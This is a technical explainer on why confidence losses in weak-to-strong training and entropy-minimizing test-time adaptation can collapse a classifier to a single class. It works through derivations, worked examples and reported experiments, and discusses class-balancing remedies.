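# Collapse to a single class under confidence losses, and the class-balancing methods used to prevent it

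## The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

One-class collapse occurs when a classifier predicts the same class for nearly every input. It is a risk with confidence losses, which are training terms that reward a model for confident predictions, whether or not they match the labels it was given. A model can get the full reward by confidently predicting one class for every input. Class-balancing methods guard against this by adding an assumption to training about how often each class should occur.

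Collapse to a single class is an old problem in machine learning with few or unreliable labels. It bears on AI safety because of experiments at OpenAI by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they tested whether a less capable model can usefully supervise a more capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that outperform them. Their best method on language tasks was a confidence loss, which they paired with a class-balancing method.

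### The weak-to-strong setup

The experiments compare three models on each task. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained language model fine-tuned on true labels for half of the dataset. It then labels the other half. The strong student is a much larger pretrained model trained only on the supervisor's labels. The third model is a copy of the large pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels. The researchers call its accuracy the strong ceiling.

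The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They tried chess puzzles and the data behind ChatGPT's reward model (the model that scores candidate replies during training), but the confidence loss succeeded on 22 standard language datasets. They turned each of these datasets into a yes-or-no task. A multiple-choice question became several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, labeled 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They kept the numbers of right and wrong answers equal, and where one class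 made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples from it until the two were even. The test sets were balanced too, so a model scores 50% whether it guesses randomly or gives the same answer to every example.

### Labels, entropy and class proportions

In this example, the question is "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" and the candidate answer is "carbon dioxide". The answer is correct, so the true label is 1. Every probability below is the probability of class 1.

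A hard label is either 0 or 1. A soft label is a probability, so a supervisor that wrongly leans toward 0 might supply 0.3. Burns and colleagues trained on soft labels. Hardening turns a probability into a hard label by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a student's prediction of 0.8 becomes the hard label 1. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabeled example and then trains on, as when the student trains on that 1.

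Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction p fits a target q:

CE(p, q) = −q·ln p − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p)

A student's prediction of 0.8 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.22 if the target is 1, 1.61 if the target is 0, and 1.19 if the target is the supervisor's soft label of 0.3. For any fixed target, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so training on soft labels of 0.3 moves the student's predictions towards 0.3.

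Entropy measures the uncertainty in a single prediction and equals the prediction's cross-entropy with itself (H(p) = CE(p, p)). A prediction of 0.5 has entropy 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Entropy falls to 0.50 at 0.8, 0.06 at 0.99, and zero at 0 or 1. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a prediction of 0.01 for "carbon dioxide" has the same low entropy as a prediction of 0.99.

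The remaining two quantities describe sets of examples. The class prior is the true share of each class in the data. If 500 of 1,000 question-answer pairs are correct, the prior for class 1 is 0.5. The average prediction is the mean of the model's predicted probabilities over a batch or dataset, and computing it requires no true labels. Four predictions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.5, while 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 average 0.85. On balanced data, an average of 0.85 over many examples suggests that the model favors class 1.

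### The loss and its mixed target

Training a student only to match weak labels pushes it to copy its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, even though a large pretrained student may already represent the task better than the supervisor. A student that can disagree has some chance of keeping its own answer where the weak label is wrong.

Burns and colleagues put this into practice by adding a confidence term to the ordinary loss:

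L = (1 − α)·CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α·CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

The symbols are:

- x, the input, here a question with a candidate answer.
- f(x), the student's predicted probability of class 1.
- f_w(x), the weak supervisor's soft label.
- t, a threshold, which the researchers reset for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fall above it.
- f̂_t(x), the student's hardened prediction: 1 if f(x) > t, and 0 otherwise.
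- α, a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the confidence term counts.

The loss looks like a compromise between two objectives, but it is the same thing as ordinary training on altered labels. Write out both cross-entropies and collect terms. The quantity −ln f(x) appears with the coefficient

m = (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂_t(x)

and −ln(1 − f(x)) appears with the coefficient (1 − α)(1 − f_w(x)) + α(1 − f̂_t(x)), which simplifies to 1 − m. So L = CE(f(x), m). The student trains on a mixed target, part weak label and part pseudo-label.

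For the photosynthesis question, suppose the supervisor's label is 0.3, the student predicts 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5, so the pseudo-label is 1. With α = 0.75, the mixed target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The loss is 0.466 whether it is computed as the cross-entropy against this mixed target or as the weighted sum of the cross-entropies against the supervisor's label and the pseudo-label.

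If we treat the target m as a constant, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is f(x) − m. When the slope is positive, the training step lowers the prediction.

| Training condition | α | Target m | f(x) − m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak labels only | 0 | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| Halfway through the warm-up, largest students | 0.375 | 0.56 | +0.24 |
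| After the warm-up, other students | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| After the warm-up, largest students | 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.025 |

With weak labels alone, the training step moves the student strongly towards the supervisor's wrong answer. At α = 0.5, the student still loses some confidence, but its target favours "correct". At α = 0.75, the step makes the student slightly more confident.

Hardening is one choice among several. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group that repeated the experiments on public models, points out that replacing the hardened label with the student's raw probability turns the confidence term into CE(f(x), f(x)), the entropy of the prediction. Training then penalizes uncertainty directly. This is why Burns and colleagues describe their loss as a close relative of entropy minimization, a 2004 technique for learning from partly labeled data. In the example, the hardened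 version of the term equals 0.22 and the entropy version equals 0.50, and both fall to zero as the prediction approaches 1.

### The weight α and the warm-up

Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 20% of training, so the student began on weak labels alone. The final value was 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for all others. For the largest students, α passed 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a later extension to several supervisors and to text generation, describes such a schedule as a gradual shift of weight from the weak labels to self-training, which means training a model on its own predictions. The delay is probably there because a student's predictions carry little information about the task before it has trained on any labels for it, so pseudo-labels from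 the first steps would be mostly noise.

The public code that accompanies the paper, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), follows a different schedule, with a default α of 0.5 and a warm-up over the first 10% of training. During the warm-up, the code multiplies α by the fraction of training completed but does not divide by the length of the warm-up, so the weight rises only to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5. The repository carries a warning that it is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings, but other groups have built on it. Results from this code therefore show the effect of a sudden switch to self-training.

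### What the loss achieved

In the main 2023 result, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The improvement held for wide gaps in capability, but for smaller students the loss did slightly worse than plain training on weak labels. OpenAI acknowledged when announcing the work that the method did not yet work on ChatGPT preference data.

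There is decent evidence that the gain came from the intended mechanism. Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors, and found that the confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. They also compared two rules for stopping training early, one that used true labels and one that used only weak labels. For large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping based on true labels improved PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain training, but only about 5 under the confidence loss. This suggests that students trained with the confidence loss were harmed less by further training, presumably because they were learning fewer of the supervisor's errors.

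The confidence loss has helped less in smaller-scale replications. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, with a p-value of .135 for the average effect. The group had expected little benefit at that size, since the original charts show hardly any for a comparable pair of models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, with OpenAI's code and default settings. With a GPT-2 supervisor, the loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ, a set of science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. With a stronger supervisor, the loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%. Whether the loss helps seems to depend on the combination of supervisor,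 student and dataset, and I would not treat the 80% figure as typical.

Research on the weak-to-strong problem has since moved to other methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. None of the four was the confidence loss. Teams of AI agents working on the same problem recovered 0.97. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, trains the student, uses its predictions to revise the labels, and trains again. Methods that feed a student's output back into its targets are therefore still in use, though this one gave no clear gain when the researchers tried it on a production-scale model.

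### How much of the target is the student's own

Once the warm-up ends, α is at least 0.5. Whatever the supervisor's label, the mixed target is at least α if the pseudo-label (the student's hardened prediction) is 1, and at most 1 − α if it is 0. For the largest students, α is 0.75, so every target lies either between 0.75 and 1 or between 0 and 0.25. The supervisor's label can shift a target within its range but cannot move it to the other class. At α = 0.5, it can at most bring the target to 0.5, and only when it is exactly 0 or 1 and contradicts the pseudo-label.

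The true answer affects this calculation only through the weak label. Suppose "carbon dioxide" is replaced with "nitrogen", so that the true label is 0, and the other numbers stay the same. The supervisor's 0.3 now favors the correct label and the student's 0.8 is a mistake, but the target is still 0.825 and the training step still makes the student a little more confident. The loss therefore protects a confident student from a weak label that disagrees with it, whether or not the student is right.

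A wrong pseudo-label on a single question adds one error. The danger is greater when the student leans towards one class across the whole batch, because a fixed threshold would then produce pseudo-labels that lean the same way. Half or more of each target comes from the student itself, and a student that gives the same confident answer to every question fully minimizes the confidence term.

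## Why one class everywhere satisfies a confidence objective

### What counts as collapse

Some models that work properly also predict the same class for nearly every input, so the definition of one-class collapse needs a second condition. With two classes, a student has collapsed to class 1 if it predicts class 1 (f(x) > 0.5) for nearly every input and its average prediction is well above the prior for class 1. Collapse to class 0 is defined symmetrically. The table uses invented numbers to compare collapse with three states that resemble it.

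| State | Class prior | Predictions | Average prediction | Average entropy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-class collapse | 0.50 | 0.99 for every input | 0.99 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Correct majority-class preference | 0.95 | 0.99 for 96% of inputs, 0.01 for the rest | 0.95 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Constant uncertain predictions | 0.50 | 0.51 for every input | 0.51 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Overconfidence with varied predictions | 0.50 | 0.99 for half of inputs, 0.01 for the other half | 0.50 | 0.06 | 70% |

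A model that correctly favors the majority class gives one answer most of the time because that answer is usually right, and it may never predict the rare class. If 3% of examples belong to class 0 and no input makes class 0 more likely than class 1, the most accurate classifier predicts class 1 every time. Its predicted probability for class 1 still averages 0.97, which matches the data.

This case is why the second condition matters. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) gives a formal definition without that condition: a model has collapsed once its probability of predicting some set of classes has fallen to zero, although those classes still occur in the data. That definition would count the classifier above as collapsed, but also a ten-class model that has stopped predicting only one class.

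Checking the second condition requires the class prior, which unlabeled data do not supply. The same problem arises in test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on unlabeled data it receives after training. According to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), collapse is hard to detect there because skewed predictions may reflect skewed data.

A model that makes the same uncertain prediction for every input also gives every input the same hard label, but its predictions have high entropy. Mann and McCallum encountered this state in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization* (2007), with a method that pushes the average prediction towards a given class prior. With three classes and a prior of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, their model could assign exactly those probabilities to every example, which matches the prior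 perfectly but makes the classifier useless. A confidence loss penalizes these uncertain predictions, but it rewards collapse, where the model confidently assigns every input to one class.

An overconfident model with varied predictions still separates the inputs into two groups. The one in the table assigns 99% probability to its predicted class and is right 70% of the time. Its predictions have entropy as low as the collapsed model's, so entropy alone cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

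### The confidence term on its own

When α is 1, the weak labels don't affect the loss. If the threshold is also fixed at 0.5, the loss on an input falls to zero as the student puts all its probability on one class, whichever class that is.

The confidence term scores each input separately, so any assignment of confident 0s and 1s to a batch gives zero loss. Burns and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, which can be labeled in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways. One of these labelings is correct and two are collapse to a single class, but the confidence term is zero for every labeling. The entropy version has the same solutions.

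*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test-time adaptation method that minimizes the entropy of a model's predictions. The paper notes that optimizing a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the class that is already most probable. To guard against this, the method optimizes a whole batch at once through parameters that all the inputs share. It adjusts only scales and shifts applied to the network's internal features, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

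Sharing parameters stops the model from tuning each prediction separately, but the model can still collapse. Suppose four inputs have logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and training can only rescale or shift all four together. (This is a simplification, since Tent's adjustments happen inside the network.) The average confidence loss starts at 0.22. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives 20, 10, −10 and −20, so the model keeps its original division of the inputs and becomes extremely confident in it. Adding 10 to every logit instead gives 12, 11, 9 and 8, which puts all four inputs in class 1. Both changes bring the loss below 0.001.

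*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two shortcuts in real networks. In its test of Tent on photographs with simulated snow, the logits grew rapidly and became increasingly aligned with a dominant class. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) reports that models adapted by entropy minimization under difficult test conditions easily end up predicting a single class for every input.

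In the early 1990s, Bridle, Heading and MacKay wrote in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* that a classifier trained without labels should be "decisive", giving a clear answer for each input, and "fair", spreading inputs evenly over the classes. They observed that either goal is trivial to achieve alone, and that a poorly constrained model may achieve both without learning anything. Any hard division of the inputs into equal groups satisfies both. For example, of the 4.3 billion two-class labelings of a batch of 32, about 601 million put 16 examples in each class. Requiring balance therefore excludes collapse but still allows many wrong labelings.

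Collapse also occurs when training can change the labels. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained image classifiers by alternately updating the network and replacing the labels with its predictions. They point out that if the only goal is for labels and predictions to match, the network can predict one class for every image and relabel every image as that class, which brings the loss to zero, its minimum. They added a penalty on the average prediction to prevent this.

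### Adding the weak labels

The loss can include the weak labels again, with the threshold kept at 0.5. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) had already used this form for object detection in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, with labels that record whether an image contains an object at a given location. They warned that too much skepticism about the labels risked producing "a delusional agent".

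The derivation assumes that the student is flexible enough to fit any target on each training example separately, and that training treats the target as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Hardened labels meet the second assumption automatically, because a slight change in a prediction doesn't change its rounded value, except at the threshold.

Let y be any hard labeling of the training examples, right or wrong, and suppose the student's predictions currently round to it. If α is above 0.5, the mixed target m(x) is above 0.5 wherever y is 1 and below 0.5 wherever y is 0. The flexible student fits these targets, so f(x) = m(x). Rounding its new predictions gives y again, so the targets don't change. The slope f(x) − m(x) is then zero on every example, and training no longer changes the student.

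This holds for every choice of y, including the one that puts all examples in class 1. With α = 0.75 and hard weak labels, the collapsed student predicts 1 where the supervisor's label is 1 and 0.75 where it is 0, so the 0 labels lower its confidence without changing the class it predicts. If the weak labels are evenly split, its average prediction is 0.875.

The student is also stable under small disturbances. A prediction of 0.75 has to fall below 0.5 before its pseudo-label flips, and until then each training step pulls it back towards 0.75.

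The correct labeling persists in the same way, so under a fixed threshold, the property that makes the confidence loss useful also keeps a collapsed student collapsed.

At α = 0.5, the result depends on how ties are broken and whether the weak labels are hard or soft. If a hard weak label of 0 contradicts a pseudo-label of 1, the target is exactly 0.5, and the rule f(x) > 0.5 turns a prediction of 0.5 into a 0. The next target is then 0, which matches the weak label. A collapse to class 0 would persist, because a weak label of 1 also gives a target of 0.5, and a tie counts as class 0. In practice, predictions hover near the threshold, and noise probably determines the outcome. Soft weak labels remove the exact tie but can leave the target close to 0.5. For example, a weak label of 0.05 and a pseudo-label of 1 give a target of 0.525.

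The argument changes if the student's raw probability replaces the hardened label, because the result then depends on whether gradients pass through the target. If the target is a fixed copy of the prediction, the confidence term's slope is f(x) − f(x) = 0 and the term has no effect. Tanaka and colleagues describe learning stalling in this way with soft labels, and they added an entropy penalty to prevent it. If the gradient passes through the target, the term becomes ordinary entropy minimization and pushes every prediction away from 0.5.

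### How much loss a collapsed student pays

Many labelings can reproduce themselves, but their losses differ. Once the student has fitted its targets, the loss on each example equals the entropy of the target. With hard weak labels, that entropy is zero wherever the student agrees with its supervisor. Where they disagree, the target is α or 1 − α. At α = 0.75, its entropy is 0.56 nats (measured with natural logarithms), so the average loss is 0.56 times the share of examples on which the student and supervisor disagree.

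| Labeling held by the student | Disagreement with weak labels | Average loss at α = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the weak labels | 0% | 0 |
| Correct labels, with a supervisor that is 70% accurate | 30% | 0.17 |
| One class everywhere, with evenly split weak labels | 50% | 0.28 |
| Reverse of the weak labels | 100% | 0.56 |

With the weak labels, collapse is no longer the best solution, since it has a loss of 0.28 and copying the labels has a loss of zero. But collapse is still stable. To move from collapse to copying, the student has to lower each disputed prediction from 0.75 to below 0.5. The loss on that example first rises from 0.56 to 0.69 and starts to fall only after the pseudo-label flips. Gradient descent takes small steps downhill, so it would normally not cross this barrier.

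In this table, predicting the correct labels also gives a higher loss than copying the weak labels. A student that can fit every weak label does better with the confidence loss than with plain imitation only if training ends at a solution other than the one with the lowest loss. This makes it hard to remove collapse just by searching for a better minimum.

The penalty for collapse shrinks as α grows. With hard, evenly split weak labels, it is 0.35 at α = 0.5, 0.16 at α = 0.9 and zero at α = 1. It also shrinks when the supervisor is less confident. Suppose α is 0.75, and half the weak labels are 0.8 and half are 0.2. The loss from copying the supervisor's classes is then no longer zero, and the loss from collapse is only 0.15 higher. If the weak labels are 0.6 and 0.4, the difference falls to 0.05.

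When most examples are unlabeled, collapse can give the lowest loss. Mann and McCallum reported that, with few labeled examples and a very large unlabeled set, entropy minimization is unstable and tends to assign every point the same label. Suppose there are 10 labeled examples, five from each class, and 10,000 unlabeled ones, and the objective adds the loss on the labeled examples to the total entropy on the unlabeled ones. A good classifier that fits the labels almost perfectly but has an average entropy of 0.1 on the unlabeled examples has a total of about 1,000. A collapsed classifier that predicts one class with probability 0.999 everywhere has a loss of about 35 from its five labeled mistakes and a total entropy of about 79, which add up to about 114.

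Weighting the entropy term by the ratio of labeled to unlabeled examples reverses the result in this example: the good classifier scores about 1 and the collapsed one about 35. Mann and McCallum chose this weighting for their tests of entropy minimization after some experimentation, and they describe the method as extremely sensitive to the weight. Their alternative, label regularization, penalizes the model when its average prediction differs from the class prior. In weak-to-strong training, every example has a weak label, so the student is at less risk of collapse than a model with ten labels, although its labels are unreliable.

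### What decides the outcome

Because so many labelings are stable, the result depends heavily on where the student starts. Once α is above 0.5, a perfectly flexible student keeps whatever labeling it has. In a real network, examples share parameters and affect each other, so even a partial lean towards one class can spread during training.

The student's first predictions depend partly on how its output layer was initialized. Burns and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with a two-class one, initialized with the weights the model already used for the tokens "0" and "1". Before training, the student therefore favors the class whose digit it would be more likely to write, which could easily be the same digit for most inputs.

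Experiments confirm that the result of entropy minimization depends on where it starts. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), a test on handwritten digits found that entropy minimization raised accuracy on new data by 9% when the initial classifier was good, but lowered it to 67% when the initial classifier was bad. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) explains entropy minimization as a kind of clustering that starts from the pretrained model's own groups. In its illustration, well-placed cluster centers settle on the right groups, while shifted centers begin well and then drift until they mix the classes.

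Language models trained to give consistent answers behave similarly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes a reward for giving the same answer as other samples from the same model, combined with a term that pulls the answers towards an even spread. It proves for a simplified model that if this term's coefficient is below 1/n, where n is the number of possible answers, the initially most common answer ends up the most common from almost every starting point. A larger coefficient can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but the term treats all answers alike, so it cannot raise the correct answer above a more common wrong one.

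Their result concerns repeated answers to a single question, so a model could collapse in that sense and still answer different questions differently. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a case closer to one-class collapse. Its models were rewarded for matching their own majority answer. After long training, they produced essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

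Lowering α gives the supervisor's labels more weight, which makes it easier to break up a collapse. At α = 0.2, a student's pseudo-label of 1 survives only if the weak label is above 0.375, so a supervisor that is confident about both classes can pull the student out. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used this value because its batches were small, to limit the randomness and instability that the confidence loss introduces within a batch. The loss still improved the student slightly.

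The drawback is that the supervisor's labels also override the model's correct answers. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) argues that giving a model's own predictions a small fixed weight limits how far training can correct a wrong label. It instead estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and gives the model's predictions more weight when that probability is higher.

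A warm-up is a compromise between high and low α. While α is below 0.5, confident weak labels can move the student's predictions across the threshold. By the time the student's own labels take over, it should have learned roughly the supervisor's class proportions. Grandvalet and Bengio gave a similar reason for raising the weight on entropy slowly in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). They expected this to help training avoid poor local minima. A warm-up helps little if the supervisor heavily favors one class, because the student then starts the later phase with the same bias.

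The last influence is what the student can represent. In any real network, some of the 4.3 billion labelings of a batch are easier to learn than others. Grandvalet and Bengio added a smoothness penalty because their entropy measure is unreliable for functions that change abruptly between data points, and Bridle and colleagues noted that simple models often cannot divide the data into complicated regions. Such limits rule out many absurd solutions but not collapse, because a constant is the simplest function a classifier can learn. A pretrained student has a better chance of learning the correct labeling if it already represents the distinction between the classes, because that labeling is then easy to learn too.

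Besides their main loss, Burns and colleagues tried two that only reward predictions for being far from 0.5, one based on entropy and one on squared distance. Both looked helpful in early tests that trained only a linear classifier on the student's internal features, but they generally did worse than the main loss when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. They also saw negative results with confidence losses when the training data were highly imbalanced or when they left out the class-balancing step. One-class collapse would produce this pattern, but other failures could too.

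## How an initial skew grows into collapse

A model can satisfy a confidence loss by predicting one class for every input, but a model that starts with varied predictions gets there only through many small training steps. In the best-measured cases, the model's predictions were already skewed towards one class before confidence training began, and training increased the skew.

Those measurements come from test-time adaptation of image models, mostly with Tent, which minimizes prediction entropy on incoming data. Tent uses no labels, so nothing in its loss opposes a growing skew, whereas a strong student has a weak label for every example. Tent also adjusts only the normalization layers, while Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their students in full. The experiments therefore show how a skew can grow, but not how large a skew would make a weakly supervised student collapse.

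### The feedback loop

An image classifier turns each image into a list of features, and its final layer draws a decision boundary through the space of possible features. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. The data change, for example because a hospital uses a different scanner. The features move but the boundary doesn't, so part of one class lands on the wrong side and the model over-predicts the other class.
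2. Entropy minimization makes each prediction more confident, which moves the misplaced examples further into the wrong class.
3. Similar examples receive similar updates, so neighbors that were still on the correct side follow.
4. The next update starts from a larger skew.

A small calculation shows why the loop speeds up. Suppose there are ten examples, five from each class, and a shift has moved one across the boundary, so that six have a logit of 1 and four have a logit of −1. Training minimizes entropy, but can only add the same constant to all ten logits. An example with logit z and predicted probability p contributes z·p(1 − p) to the update of that constant, which is positive if the model predicts class 1 and negative otherwise.

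| Constant added so far | Logits of the six | Logits of the four | Average push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.126 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.152 |

Entropy is flat around a prediction of 0.5, so the four examples lose influence as they approach the boundary. Once they cross it, they push the model in the same direction as the other six.

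With hardened pseudo-labels and a fixed threshold of 0.5, training instead moves the average prediction towards the share of pseudo-labels in class 1. In the example, the average prediction starts at 0.55 and the share is 0.6, so training stops once the constant reaches about 0.28, before any of the four examples cross the boundary. If one of them had started at −0.1, it would have crossed, the share would have risen to 0.7, and the constant would have kept growing. In this simplified setting, hardened pseudo-labels lead to collapse only if there are enough examples near the boundary to keep crossing it.

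Weak labels further slow the growth of the skew. With α = 0.75 and weak labels that average 0.5, the average target in the example is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.575 instead of 0.6.

In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) prove a version of the loop for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of each class name. Image corruption makes the features of different images more alike. If they become similar enough, the model ranks the same class first for every image, and the average probability of that class is at least exp(−E), where E is the average entropy. This lower bound is about 0.61 when the average entropy is 0.5, and 0.90 when it is 0.1. Once the same class ranks first for every image, minimizing entropy must end in collapse. Kang and Guo tested seven models on corrupted images and observed collapse in nearly all of them.

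A classifier can collapse even from a balanced start. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) gives an example with two equally common classes, each a bell curve on a line, and a classifier whose only adjustable parameter is the position of its boundary. The boundary starts in the best possible place, but entropy is lowest when it lies far to one side. Minimizing entropy therefore produces a classifier that always predicts the same class, even though the data haven't changed. In the ten-example calculation, an even split likewise gives an initial push of zero, but any small disturbance grows.

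### Measurements before and after adaptation

Nielen and colleagues measured the skew directly. They trained an image classifier to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue samples from one hospital, each labeled normal or tumor. They then adapted it to samples from other hospitals, which used different stains and scanners. They held out 20% of the new samples and counted how often the model predicted each class on them before and after entropy minimization. They repeated the test on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with simulated noise, blur and weather.

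| New data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 2 → hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 → hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, moderate noise | Christmas stocking (most predicted after adaptation) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, heaviest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, the same training that causes collapse elsewhere nearly removed the skew. The likely reason is that the training pulls similar examples together, so tumor samples move to the side where most of them already are. At hospital 5, the model called only 15% of samples tumors when half of them were, so it must have misclassified at least 70% of the tumor samples. Training would then move the remaining tumor samples to the normal side. At hospital 4, the model must have misclassified at least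 about 26% of the tumor samples, so most of them could have been on the correct side and pulled the others over.

The figures for hospital 4 are not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, the unadapted model has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 92% there, but with 62.8% of its predictions normal, it can be at most about 87%. The contrast between the two hospitals is more reliable than the exact starting share of normal predictions, and four cases are too few to locate a tipping point.

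The initial skew can favor one specific class. With fog, the model classified a quarter of all images as geysers before adaptation began. Nielen and colleagues suggest this happened because fog makes photographs look like pictures of geysers.

### Equal weight for each predicted class

A severe shift could cause both the skew and the collapse, without the skew causing the collapse. To test this, Nielen and colleagues changed only how much each predicted class counts in the loss. They weighted each example by 1/(K·P), where K is the number of classes and P is the share of the model's recent predictions that fall in the example's predicted class. At hospital 5, where the model initially predicts "normal" 85% of the time, a sample predicted to be normal gets a weight of 0.59 and one predicted to be a tumor gets 3.33, so each group supplies half of the total weight. Because one batch may contain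 only a few of the classes, they estimated P with a running average over batches.

Plain entropy minimization left the classifier at about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs. With the weights, the classifier did not collapse on any pair. Average balanced accuracy across the pairs was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent, and 96.5% with the weights. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the same type of network scored 31.4% without adaptation, 32.2% with Tent, and 49.7% with the weights.

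This is good evidence that the skew helps cause the collapse, but it isn't a complete explanation. In the ten-example calculation, the weights cancel the first push but not the later ones, so their success in real networks probably depends on the two groups' features being able to move separately.

Much of the improvement on the hospital data also seems to come from correcting a misplaced boundary. Nielen and colleagues report that the ROC-AUC rose only from 97.0% before adaptation to 98.8% after it. This metric is the probability that a model scores a random tumor sample above a random normal one. The model therefore already ranked the samples well before adaptation, and a better threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

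The method does worse when its estimate of P is poor. When the ImageNet-C images arrived sorted by class, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached 42.2% accuracy with the default running average and 56.2% with a slower one, compared with 53.0% for Tent. With one image per batch and no running average, the weights have no effect and the method reduces to Tent. The method also pushes the model to predict every class equally often, even when some classes are more common than others.

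### Accuracy that rises before it falls

Early improvement doesn't rule out later failure. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a two-dimensional example. Two classes form overlapping clouds of points, one on the left and one on the right, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The researchers then rotate the data slightly and add noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Tent can adjust only the weight of each coordinate.

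With moderate noise, accuracy rises and stays high. With much stronger noise, accuracy rises while the boundary turns towards the best angle for the rotated data, then falls as the boundary turns past it. The noise spreads the points widely in one direction, so a classifier that relies on that direction places most points far from its boundary. Its predictions become very confident but have little to do with the true classes.

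The data are centered and the classifier has no constant term, so it still assigns about half of the points to each class rather than collapsing to one. Press and colleagues use "collapse" more broadly than this report does, for any fall below the accuracy of the unadapted model.

Tent did far worse than the unadapted model on a long test stream of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption slowly gives way to another. On the easiest version of the stream, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy and the unadapted model 34.1%. On the medium version, the averages were 1.4% and 17.3%. However, Tent did not collapse on CIFAR10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes, even after 100 million images.

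The remedy in *RDumb* is to restore the original weights every 1,000 steps. On the medium stream, this raised the accuracy of a refined version of Tent from 1.1% to 38.9%. Resetting works because adaptation is fast. The refined version reached its best accuracy on each type of corruption after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* objects that a fixed schedule ignores the actual risk of collapse and discards everything the model has learned.

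The closest of these experiments to the hardened confidence loss is in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025). It adapted a vision transformer to 15 kinds of corruption in sequence, and one baseline trained the model on its own pseudo-labels. That baseline's error rate was lower than Tent's on each of the first nine kinds, but it jumped to 93.8% on the tenth, fog, and stayed above 98% on the remaining five.

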